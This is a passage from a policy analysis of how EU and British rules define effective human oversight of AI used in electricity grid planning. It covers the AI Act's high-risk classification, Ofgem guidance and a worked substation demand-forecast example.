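AESIA also recommends an interface that presents the same information differently to managers and technicians. It advises having a governance structure that includes business managers, technical staff, lawyers and auditors, and training that ends with an assessment. The system should record what it proposed and what the person finally did. With those records, an investigator could see whether the planner ever departed from the forecast.

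For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It discourages "human on the loop", which it defines as review after the system has acted. Others use the term for monitoring while the system works. Validating every action is workable for a planner with one substation, but much less so if AI agents produce thousands of studies a year. AESIA doesn't explain how validation would remain effective at that volume.

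The guideline's documentation list shows how easily oversight can turn into paperwork. Of its 32 items, 24 are requirements documents and manuals covering the Act's other articles, such as those on data, records and cybersecurity. The one item on the forced-error mode is a manual from the provider describing the function. The list doesn't include the deployer's results, so a utility could assemble every document without recording how many planted errors its planners caught.

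AESIA said it would update the guideline once the Digital Omnibus passed, but the December 2025 revision still appears to be the latest. That revision also refers readers to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, that no longer covers oversight. Serbia's standards institute lists only logging in that part's scope (ISS, *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026*, 2026). Human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN published it in Germany as a draft on 7 August 2026 and closed its consultation on 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

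The draft is organised around abilities very similar to those in Article 14, so readers can compare the two documents.

| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | Measures that AESIA recommends | Clauses in the draft that DIN published |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Monitoring interface, training with an assessment | Continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention, retrospective review |
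| Remain aware of automation bias | Forced-error mode, training | Awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias |
| Interpret the output | Plain language, general overview before detail, counterfactuals | Interpretation support, training material |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A person validates each action | Separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing |
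| Intervene or stop | Immediate deactivation, with a plan for continuing the work | Transition to a safe state |

A counterfactual is a statement of how the output would change if the input changed. A planner could use one directly, by asking what the forecast would be if half the data centres were never built.

The draft also has clauses on reaction time, overload, periodic review of who does the overseeing, cases where nobody could intervene in real time, and limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures. These clauses suggest that its drafters see oversight as something that can fail, much as safety engineers do. But according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft isn't specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A utility that buys a forecast would therefore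 encounter it mostly through whatever the vendor supplies.

Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the AI Act, which covers providers' quality management. That presumption has applied to the standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The oversight standard is still a draft. ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international draft, also gives guidance on human oversight. DIN opened it for comment until February 2026 (*Information technology*, 2025).

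So private standards bodies will largely decide what effective oversight means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about how the standards are made, according to the European Commission's reply to the resulting inquiry. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Price is also a barrier to transparency, since DIN charges from 105.20 euros for the draft on oversight.

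Official guidance on the duties themselves has been slow as well. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* set out the Commission's plans for 2026, which included guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The draft the Commission released in May dealt only with which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

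### The older test in data-protection law

European lawyers had to define what counts as a real human decision well before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

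The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "approve". The EU's data-protection authorities addressed this in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under these, a human's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. In the substation example, a planner who sees the total but not the 40 megawatts of data-centre demand inside it would not meet that standard.

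The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general explanation, treating the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions, but the German court handling her case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the person would have no effective protection, because the agency would deny making the decision and the lender wouldn't have the information to explain it.

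Article 22 protects individuals, so it hardly ever applies to infrastructure planning. A forecast of 130 megawatts isn't a decision about a person, and the data-centre developers behind it are companies. The Court's reasoning can still help identify nominal oversight. If a utility's planners adopt almost every forecast from a vendor, the vendor is effectively setting the demand figure, even if the contract describes the forecasts as advisory. High agreement alone doesn't prove that oversight is nominal, since the forecasts might all be good, so the utility would also need to know what happened when forecasts were bad.

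Genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the AI Act, however, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person is added, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox. A provider therefore can't avoid the Act's duties by promising that someone will check the output.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in 2026. It is a self-assessment tool and not a legal test, but it fills several gaps in Article 26 by specifying what reviewers need. Under the checklist, reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while they review. They should be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. The institution should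 regularly plant errors, record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, and sometimes test their judgement without the software. It should also audit a sample of decisions, perhaps 10 percent, that includes different types of outcome.

A planning office could adopt nearly all of this, but the EDPS's suggestion to track how often reviewers override the system needs care. A manager who treats a high override rate as a sign of vigilance may encourage the kind of small, uninformed changes that made sales forecasts worse.

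### Criticisms and replies

The main scholarly objection, made by Green, is that the law gives people a job they do badly and so legitimises flawed tools. Article 14's defenders can reply that the Act doesn't rely on the overseer alone, because paragraph 2 directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. The EDPS likewise says that oversight in general is no "silver bullet". It adds that a system which needs frequent human correction to avoid harm shouldn't go into production until its owner has properly mitigated the risks.

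That reply is right about the structure of the Act but doesn't fully answer Green, because a vendor might still tolerate a weak forecast if a planner is going to check it. The better answer is to require evidence that the planner catches the forecast's errors. Article 14 arguably lets regulators require this already, since paragraph 1 uses the word "effectively", and oversight that has never caught a planted error is hard to call effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points to the standards under development as the future guide to such testing. Green's objection will be much weaker if the final version keeps its clause on testing for automation bias and sets a pass mark, but not if it only requires that a test take place.

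In a 2025 paper on automation bias in the AI Act, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although much of it comes from the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. They propose that the standards refer to current research on the subject and hold both providers and deployers to account. Their objection seems sound. Article 26 requires deployers to supply competent people and support, but it leaves them free to organise the work, and a deadline set by the utility can undo the benefit of an interface designed by the vendor.

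Oversight rules could also create Elish's moral crumple zones. AESIA explains the automation-bias requirement partly as a way to make people aware that final responsibility for a prediction or decision lies with those who interact with the system. If a utility adopted that as its policy, the planner would be held responsible for a forecast whose data and settings other people chose. By contrast, the EDPS checklist requires a search for root causes after a failure and explicitly rejects scapegoating. Article 26 is compatible with either policy, because it requires the utility to give the planner authority but doesn't specify how much blame the planner should bear.

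## Do the EU rules reach the models used in planning?

The EU rules mostly don't reach the models used in planning. A utility has to comply with Article 14 only if its AI tool counts as high-risk, and nearly all planning tools fall outside that category under the interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives 23 June as the end of the consultation, but the Commission's web page for the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version won't be binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the chapter on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification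 on high-risk AI* (2026), that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The test for critical infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists the uses of AI that are high-risk. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list is exhaustive, so the Commission could add planning models only by amending the annex through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and not by rewriting its guidelines.

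The European Commission adds the condition that a member state must have identified the system's user as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. RTR, the Austrian regulator, also treats this designation as necessary in *Risk levels of AI systems*. The same software can therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator and unregulated at a small municipal utility that no member state has designated.

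Vendors have to classify a system before selling it, but a customer may keep its critical status confidential. The Commission says a vendor can choose to meet the high-risk requirements whoever the customer is, and a utility can demand compliance in its contract without explaining why.

The Commission ties "management and operation" to a list of essential services, so planning may be covered even though planners don't manage or operate anything. For electricity, the list includes the "operation, maintenance and development" of distribution and transmission systems. For roads, it includes network planning. (The lists for gas, water and heating mention neither development nor planning.) A designated grid operator that uses AI to plan new lines is therefore plausibly working within the listed infrastructure. A vendor could still dispute this, since the Commission describes systems used "in"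 an asset or network, and a planning model runs in an office, often for an asset that doesn't exist yet.

### Why a forecast isn't a safety component

The term "safety component" is the obstacle to applying the EU rules to planning tools. Under the definition the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them.

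Under the European Commission's draft, the rules cover an AI system only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It can do so by detecting dangerous situations or a need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, or supervising another system that does the protecting. Tools that only support, inform, organise or optimise are not covered. Anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm.

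The growing city's forecast of 130 megawatts fails this test, because the draft lists very similar tools as examples of systems that are not high-risk. One forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid, and another predicts consumption at transmission, regional or local level. The Commission doesn't say how far ahead these tools forecast. But a forecast for tonight is much closer to a possible blackout than a forecast for 2034, so if the first is not high-risk, the second must not be either. The software that dropped the customer contract also fails the test, since it compares costs, which is optimisation. A siting tool does much the same, and a document reader like PJM's HyperQ only provides information.

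The most revealing example is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances, the short-term gaps between generation and consumption, perhaps every 15 minutes and under a person's supervision. The Commission concedes that a malfunction could mislead the operator and the market, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still excludes the system for "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm". A planning error that takes eight years to have an effect is even less direct, so the same reasoning would exclude planning models too.

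Two kinds of planning tool come closer to counting as safety components. One is a learned model that replaces a power-flow study and predicts whether any line would overload after a failure. Its purpose is arguably to prevent damage, but it isn't a component in the grid, and protection equipment would still disconnect an overloaded line, so it probably falls outside the definition as well. The other is a tool that decides which ageing equipment to replace. The Commission's example of a safety component that detects maintenance needs is an AI system that finds worn parts which may need replacement, provided that neglecting them could directly cause physical harm. Choosing which transformers to replace over the next ten years is a planning task, so this looks like the most likely way for the Act to reach a planning department.

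The July amendment complicates matters because it came two months after the Commission's draft. It was meant to narrow the category. In the recitals, the explanatory text that precedes a law's articles, the European Parliament and Council say that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk, and that a safety function depends on the purpose the provider states. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, where these are unrelated to safety. But the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", and it doesn't require the danger to be direct. The Commission's draft, by contrast, includes a system only if it performs one of the protective functions.

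A determined lawyer could use that gap to argue that the rules cover imbalance forecasts. Blackouts endanger people, the Commission accepts that bad imbalance forecasts can disrupt supply, and the statute's test depends on the effects of failure. The wording alone does not seem to settle whether these forecasts are covered.

The argument is weaker for a demand forecast, because planners revise the figure every year or so and have many chances to correct it before anyone loses power. If such a remote link were enough, almost any software that a utility uses would qualify. The final guidelines will have to address the new paragraph.

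### Similar tools on opposite sides

The draft's examples are meant to help vendors classify their products, but several are hard to tell apart. The systems in the middle column are high-risk only if a designated critical entity uses them.

| Task | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Finding anomalies in grid data | Supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Warns the control room of a likely outage, or informs later improvements |
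| Maintenance | Detects worn parts whose neglect could directly cause harm | Predicts maintenance needs of roads or gas pipelines |
| Prediction | Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicts electricity demand, data-network load or grid imbalances |
| Road traffic | Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Analyses traffic flow without triggering any change |

The same examples appear on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, so the conflicts aren't a slip in one copy of the document.

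Both anomaly detectors can inform decisions about load distribution, but the Commission treats only one as high-risk. That one supports the people who make those decisions. The other warns an operator of a coming outage, and the operator can then switch loads to prevent it. The Commission excludes this warning system because it is one precaution among several and because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. The second reason applies only to false alarms. If operators have come to rely on the system and it misses a real problem, they may do nothing, which is an error of omission.

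In the maintenance examples, whether a tool is high-risk depends on whether other safeguards exist. The pipeline tool is not high-risk because separate safety systems keep working if it fails. This is a reasonable distinction, but for its road example the European Commission also argues that the system can function without the tool. Recital 55 of the Act, which RTR quotes, describes safety components as things that aren't necessary for the system to function. The Commission uses this point to classify a detector of heavy vehicles on weak bridges as high-risk, comparing it to an emergency button. It therefore treats the same property as a reason to include the bridge detector and to exclude the road maintenance tool.

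Software that translates in real time between a control centre and drivers counts as high-risk because misunderstandings can be dangerous. Yet it does not seem to protect the physical integrity of a road more directly than an imbalance forecast protects that of a grid.

A planning tool's status under the EU rules depends less on its label ("forecasting", "maintenance", "anomaly detection") than on the purpose its vendor states and on what else would prevent the harm if the tool failed. A replacement-planning tool is closer to the high-risk category if its vendor advertises it as a way to prevent transformer fires than if the vendor sells the same code as a way to get more out of the maintenance budget.

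### When a person makes the decision

The Commission says that adding a person doesn't change whether a system's purpose is on the list. Human involvement can matter only under a separate exemption in Article 6(3), for listed systems that pose no significant risk. A person's role can help the provider show that the software qualifies because it does narrow procedural or preparatory work, or only improves something a person has already finished.

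Yet the draft's exclusions for electricity repeatedly mention a person. The outage-warning system only "enriches the decision-making options" in the control room and doesn't act by itself. The excluded anomaly detector passes its findings to an operator to check. In the section on heating, a patrol robot at a power plant lacks a safety function because it can detect a problem but can't intervene.

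The Commission could reply that the person's role shows what the software is for. A warning light and an automatic brake do have different functions, even if both prevent crashes. But the Commission's list of safety functions starts with monitoring and detection, and a system that only detects always leaves the action to someone or something else. If leaving the action to others were enough to exclude a system, it would be hard to justify the Commission's classification of a pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk.

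Article 14 is supposed to ensure that the person who decides can question the software. But if, by this reasoning, a tool falls outside the Act because a person decides, the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether that person has the information, time or authority to disagree with its output. The substation forecast then goes unregulated partly because a planner signs off on the project, although nobody has tested whether she would catch a bad forecast.

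She has some protection under Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not. But the European Parliament and Council weakened it in July. A utility must now take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the article explicitly doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level.

A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Neither duty applies if the forecasting product falls outside point 2, so a regulator couldn't use the database to find out which utilities plan with AI.

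### What high-risk status would add, and when

If a replacement-planning tool does qualify, the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council gave late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The whole Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

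Many tools will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the December date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a model every year on new data counts as a significant design change. It is also unclear which publicly owned grid companies count as public authorities.

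Critical infrastructure also gets special treatment that makes its AI less visible to outsiders:

- Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers register most Annex III systems in the EU database, but member states handle registration for critical infrastructure nationally. The exception doesn't cover systems exempted under Article 6(3), so a harmless infrastructure tool may appear in the EU database while a high-risk one doesn't.
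- The European Commission's *Article 27* confirms that deployers don't have to assess the effects of these systems on fundamental rights.
- The right to an explanation doesn't apply either, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows. For most other Annex III systems, a person can ask the deployer what role the AI played in a decision that significantly affects them.

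Security presumably explains some of this, since a public list of the protective systems in a power grid would be useful to attackers. Security is a less convincing reason for planning tools. Suppose the utility needs a family's land for the substation. Even if the siting tool were high-risk under point 2, the family couldn't use Article 86 to ask how the software had influenced the choice. Other laws may give them that right.

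### Should the scope be wider?

Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, an article for energy executives, read the Act more broadly than the Commission does. It described energy AI systems as often high-risk, because the definition of critical infrastructure is broad and a component can qualify through the effects of its failure. The Act's wording partly supports that reading, but the Commission's examples now count against it.

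The European Commission defends a limited list as proportionate because it spares most AI systems in these sectors an unnecessary burden. Its case is fairly good for planning tools. A utility might revise a forecasting model several times a year, and formal compliance work on each significant revision would cost money and slow corrections. The Act also regulates only AI, so a planner who extends last decade's trend in a spreadsheet has no duties under it. Heavy duties on a machine-learning forecast could therefore push utilities towards a worse method.

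Article 14's purpose is another reason for caution, because it includes preventing blackouts but hardly extends to preventing unnecessary bills. A reviewer with this legal duty would have a reason to approve high forecasts without much scrutiny, and the city could build the unnecessary substation as a result.

The argument from existing safeguards is much weaker. In the Commission's example, demand forecasting falls outside the rules because other systems handle the core safety functions. Imagine that the city's forecast had been 95 megawatts instead of 130, so the utility built nothing and signed no contract with customers. In 2034 demand reaches 115 megawatts, but the existing substation can carry only 100. Control-room operators cannot produce the missing 15 megawatts, so the protection equipment works as designed and disconnects part of the city to save the transformer. The safeguard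 the Commission relies on protects the equipment from the forecast's error but passes the harm on to customers.

Directness is also a poor measure of how much harm an error can do. A faulty pressure sensor affects one part of a water network, and someone can replace it in a day. An error in a forecast that several utilities share could leave them all short of capacity at once, and new substations take years to build. Recital 55, as the Commission summarises it, covers large-scale danger to people and disruption to social and economic life, both of which planning errors can cause, though slowly.

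The narrow reading is probably legally correct, at least for demand forecasts, but it rests partly on an assumption about backups that doesn't hold for planning. Adding forecasts to Annex III would only make Article 14 apply to them, whereas rules written for planning could cover errors in both directions.

Until such rules exist, a utility can rely on its contracts, as the Commission suggests to vendors' customers. It can write the Act's disclosure duties, and the forced-error mode that Spain's agency recommends, into the contract for an unregulated forecast. A large grid operator can probably get those terms, but a small municipal utility buying a standard product may not.

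## How has Great Britain specified oversight in its energy sector?

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, has published AI guidance that covers planning and demand forecasting but creates no new duties, whereas the EU's oversight duties are binding but do not cover most planning tools. The first edition of Ofgem's guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), came out in May 2025, and the second, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), came out a year later.

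### Outcomes instead of rules

Britain's network companies and energy suppliers hold licences that require them, among other things, to treat consumers fairly. Ofgem considers the existing framework adequate for governing AI, at least for now, so its guidance only adds advice on good practice. It names four outcomes for companies to aim for (AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable) and mostly lets them decide how to achieve them. Ofgem argues that prescriptive rules would have to account for every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes this fast. It says companies should instead manage each risk in proportion to its likelihood and the harm it could do.

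This approach works best when a regulator can see the outcome. If a supplier's AI system overcharges customers, complaints arrive within weeks and Ofgem can enforce the licence. But nobody can check a forecast for 2034 until 2034, and by then the substation based on it will already have been built.

The four outcomes also fit planning imperfectly. Ofgem's main legal objective is to protect current and future consumers, who would suffer from a blackout and pay for an unneeded substation. In principle, this gives Ofgem reason to care about forecasts that are too high as well as too low, a concern that Article 14 of the EU AI Act hardly covers. But avoiding unnecessary cost isn't one of the four outcomes, and "fair" in the guidance mostly concerns bias and discrimination. A utility would have to identify the problem itself, under the general advice to manage risks of harm to consumers.

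### Who challenges the model

Independent challenge, in the strict sense, means that competent people who did not build a model test it and its assumptions, and can force changes. Ofgem also wants "robust independent challenge", but says that a company can provide it through its board or through "effective management". It doesn't ask for challengers with their own data or the power to stop a project. In the substation example, a manager closely questioning the planner about the 130-megawatt forecast would probably count as independent challenge under Ofgem's approach. But if the manager relies on the same list of applications as the forecast, the questions won't reveal that some of the data centres are speculative.

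Ofgem holds board members accountable, gives them ultimate oversight and makes them responsible for deciding what to delegate. To do this, they need competence, regular metrics, time for meaningful discussion, and awareness of the models' assumptions and possible shortcomings. A board that lacks the expertise can co-opt specialists or take training. A utility that followed this advice would tell its directors about the 40 megawatts of data-centre demand, which would make it harder for each of them to assume that someone else had looked into it.

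Ofgem also says that people who make decisions about AI should have appropriate "skills, knowledge, tools, and authority". Those who manage its risks should have experience of designing, developing, using and operating AI, and should know the company's assets and the suppliers it depends on. Ofgem suggests that companies consider appointing an AI officer and test staff's knowledge of internal policies. Like Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the advice on competence doesn't mention time or incentives, so an overworked planner who gets a bonus for approving projects could still meet its criteria.

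### How much human oversight is enough?

Ofgem recommends human oversight "from the earliest stage" to control risk, and advises companies to consider both overconfidence in AI and a lack of trust in it. The experiments on human review support both concerns. But Ofgem doesn't say how a company could tell whether its reviewers trust AI too much or too little. It sets no error rate, number of test cases or maximum workload.

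The omission matters because Ofgem expects so much of the people and equipment around the AI. It says that determining the reliability of an AI component is difficult, and that determining its overall uncertainty may be impossible, so the broader system will probably have to contribute much of the reliability. Ofgem has no equivalent, for a planner reading a forecast, of the one failure in ten that the Health and Safety Executive assumes for plant operators. A utility can list her review as a safeguard without ever having measured how many errors she catches. (Ofgem does suggest that metrics for such controls may be useful, so a utility could plant errors and count. It just doesn't have to.)

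In its advice on AI failures, Ofgem asks companies to consider whether AI will erode their staff's skills. It also suggests monitoring AI with independent systems, such as a different kind of AI or conventional software.

Ofgem's advice also covers forecasting, such as predicting when equipment will fail and how much electricity customers will use. These forecasts span timescales that support both operations and planning. Ofgem advises companies to ask whether an AI model is more appropriate than a traditional one, and to combine several methods to help explain the AI's output.

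This is good advice for the growing city, as long as the planner looks at the difference between the models instead of blending them. Suppose a traditional forecast, which extrapolates from households and existing businesses, puts the 2034 peak at 90 megawatts, and the AI puts it at 130. The 40-megawatt gap is the data-centre demand, so she can see from the comparison what to investigate. If the utility averages the two, it gets 110, the same figure as if it had assumed that half the data-centre demand arrives, but nobody chose that assumption and nobody could detect it from the final number.

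### What the second edition changed

Ofgem kept its wording on independent challenge and mostly added material on transparency and explainability, which it had discussed with the industry in workshops in January and February 2026. It added this material because companies had moved from early pilots to using AI more widely in their operations, including more advanced systems and agents.

Under a new governance practice, companies should make specific teams and individuals accountable for monitoring, validating and interpreting AI results. Companies should also keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, and give users a way to escalate any that look incorrect, biased or opaque. In the substation example, such a record could show why the customer contract disappeared from the shortlist. The escalation route would help less, because a tidy list of three sites with costs wouldn't look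 incorrect, biased or opaque.

Ofgem also changed its tone slightly. In 2025, it wrote that good governance should "establish trust" in AI. In 2026, it wrote that governance should produce "appropriate levels of trust", which allows that the right level may be low. However, it became milder about future rules. Its chief executive wrote in the first edition that Ofgem had "not ruled out going further", but the foreword to the second says only that Ofgem will consider whether its approach needs refining.

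### From good practice to evidence

Ofgem has since turned to AI assurance, which means measuring whether an AI system meets criteria such as regulations or a company's own standards, and communicating the evidence. Its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), ran from 17 June to 12 August. In it, Ofgem acknowledged that governance frameworks may not show how an AI system performs in practice. Its early conversations with the industry suggested that companies had no shared understanding of what evidence would be sufficient. Ofgem asked them how rigorous assurance should be for high-impact uses, and what part independent audits and certification should play.

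Those questions could lead to the missing measure of adequate oversight, but Ofgem framed them largely around operating the energy system. Although it listed network planning among the uses of AI, it described the energy system in terms of safety-critical networks, decisions in or near real time, sensor data and cascading failures. One gap it identified was in real-time monitoring of AI performance. For a forecast of 2034 demand, such monitoring would show whether the software was running and whether its inputs had changed, but not whether the forecast was right.

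Ofgem proposed no new requirements, and planned a formal consultation for early 2027 if the case for guidance proved strong. The consultation that followed, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, seeks feedback on a proposal to introduce guidance. This would again be good practice guidance, so a company could presumably decline to run any test of human oversight it included.

Ofgem's work on investment decisions comes closer to planning. Every four months, Ofgem holds an AI Reg Lab, where companies discuss real or hypothetical uses of AI with a panel of experts. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), published in August, gives lessons from the July session for companies that want AI to support investment decisions in critical infrastructure. Participants agreed that people must remain accountable for these decisions, and that AI used for large capital investments needs stronger validation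 and human oversight than AI used for lower-risk purposes. They also concluded that nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if they can't explain or challenge it.

That last principle, applied strictly, would go further than anything in the guidance. The planner couldn't use the shortlist of sites until someone had shown her how the software produced it and let her contest the result. But Ofgem published the findings as the participants' views, not its own policy. How well the principle works also depends on what she asks to have explained. The vendor could explain convincingly why each of the three sites is on the list without mentioning the contract.

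### The legal test for decisions about individuals

British law has a test of human involvement, but it concerns decisions about individuals. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

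If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, is based on their personal data and lacks meaningful human involvement, the organisation must give them information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act also lets ministers make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

Like the GDPR test, this one doesn't cover a demand forecast. It might cover a siting tool that picks a family's land, but the family would have to show that the choice of site was a significant decision about them, based at least partly on their personal data. The utility would reply that a planner made the choice. The two sides could then dispute whether the planner's involvement was meaningful, and the Act sets no catch rate or minimum review time to settle that. The family could still take the dispute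 to the data-protection regulator or a court, whereas they have no comparable way to enforce Ofgem's recommendation of human oversight.

### Planning by probability

The government is considering much larger changes to how Britain plans its grid. In September 2026 it published *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review by Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy. According to an interim plan in June, Yu had drawn on more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and over 40 expert interviews. One of the review's four groups of recommendations calls for clear governance as AI becomes more autonomous, and another calls for a move to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning".

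In Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), Yu recommends using ongoing assessments of the likelihood and potential harm of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. Planners currently prepare for fixed worst cases, which can be expensive. Yu also proposes a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

The growing city shows what this would mean for a reviewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new substation costs £40 million and the customer contract costs £6 million. The contract covers demand of up to 115 megawatts. If demand reaches 130, the resulting outages cost £50 million. A planner who prepares for the worst case builds the substation, because 130 is possible. A risk-based planner compares £40 million with the expected cost of relying on the contract:

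expected cost = £6 million + (probability of 130 megawatts × £50 million)

If the probability is 30 percent, the contract has an expected cost of £21 million and is clearly the better choice. The two options cost the same at 68 percent, and above that the substation is cheaper.

In this example, the contract stays in the comparison, and the utility avoids spending £40 million on a remote possibility. But the decision now depends on a probability, which is harder to check than a worst case. Anyone can see whether a plan covers 130 megawatts. If the model gives demand a 30 percent chance of reaching 130 megawatts and it does, the estimate may still have been right. To find out, the utility would need many such forecasts with known outcomes, which planners rarely have.

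The result also depends on how the utility values outages. If it puts the cost of the same outages at £200 million, the break-even probability falls to 17 percent and the substation becomes the better option. Someone has to choose that figure and be accountable for it, however accurate the forecast is. Risk-based planning therefore needs stronger oversight than the method it would replace, especially of the probabilities and the cost assigned to outages.

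The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued a call for evidence, *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), on the same day that the government published Yu's report. The call closed on 6 November. Part of it describes a possible future in which AI agents largely run the energy system. The department lists "meaningful human oversight" as a risk in that future, because people could remain formally accountable while the AI had the more complete view of the system. It gives the example of a control-room operator who can't scrutinise thousands of variables a second.

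The department suggests introducing AI in stages, transferring responsibility gradually, and using shadow operation, in which an AI system runs alongside the existing process without controlling anything. Shadow operation suits a control room, where a few months of comparison can reveal a lot. A planning model could run in shadow for five years without anyone learning whether its long-term forecasts were right, though the utility would learn where the model's results differed from the planners'.

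The department says that software could continually reassess where the grid needs reinforcement, whereas today's planning and consent procedures rely on evidence from one point in time. New modelling could therefore make a decision out of date before construction begins. If, a month after the planner signs, the forecast falls from 130 megawatts to 115, somebody needs a duty to reopen the decision and a rule for how large a change justifies doing so. Otherwise, either she has approved a plan that the model no longer supports, or the plan changes without her approval.

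The department also warns that day-to-day operating choices could build in assumptions about future capacity, and so shape investment before anyone formally decides on it. The screening tool in the substation example shapes investment in this way on a smaller scale.

None of this is policy yet. The government intends to respond to Yu in its first AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which may lead to changes in funding, legislation or regulation.

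### Flexibility or enforceability?

Energy companies have argued for keeping the guidance voluntary. Their trade association, Energy UK (2025), described the draft of the first edition as a toolkit to help with compliance, and said that failing to follow the guidance should not in itself lead to compliance action. Energy UK also supported what it understood to be Ofgem's approach of reacting to problems and taking no action where the risk to customers is low.

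Energy UK's concern about such general advice is reasonable. Companies could not know in advance whether an inspector would consider their skills "appropriate" or their records "proportionate", and some might avoid AI or produce extra paperwork to be safe.

The argument for responding to harm after it occurs is weaker for planning. A single forecast can look low-risk because it is only one input to a decision whose effects are years away. By the time customers notice the harm, Ofgem can penalise the company but can't recover the money spent on construction.

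Others want firmer expectations. Respondents to Ofgem's consultation on an AI sandbox, a controlled environment for testing AI before live use, asked for a proportionate approach with stricter requirements for uses that affect critical national infrastructure (Ofgem, 2026). In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper for the technology trade association techUK, Buckley (2026) calls for criteria to determine when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. She wants existing sector regulators to help develop them, and asks the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. She adds that most of these operators buy their AI, so the purchase is a good time to demand evidence.

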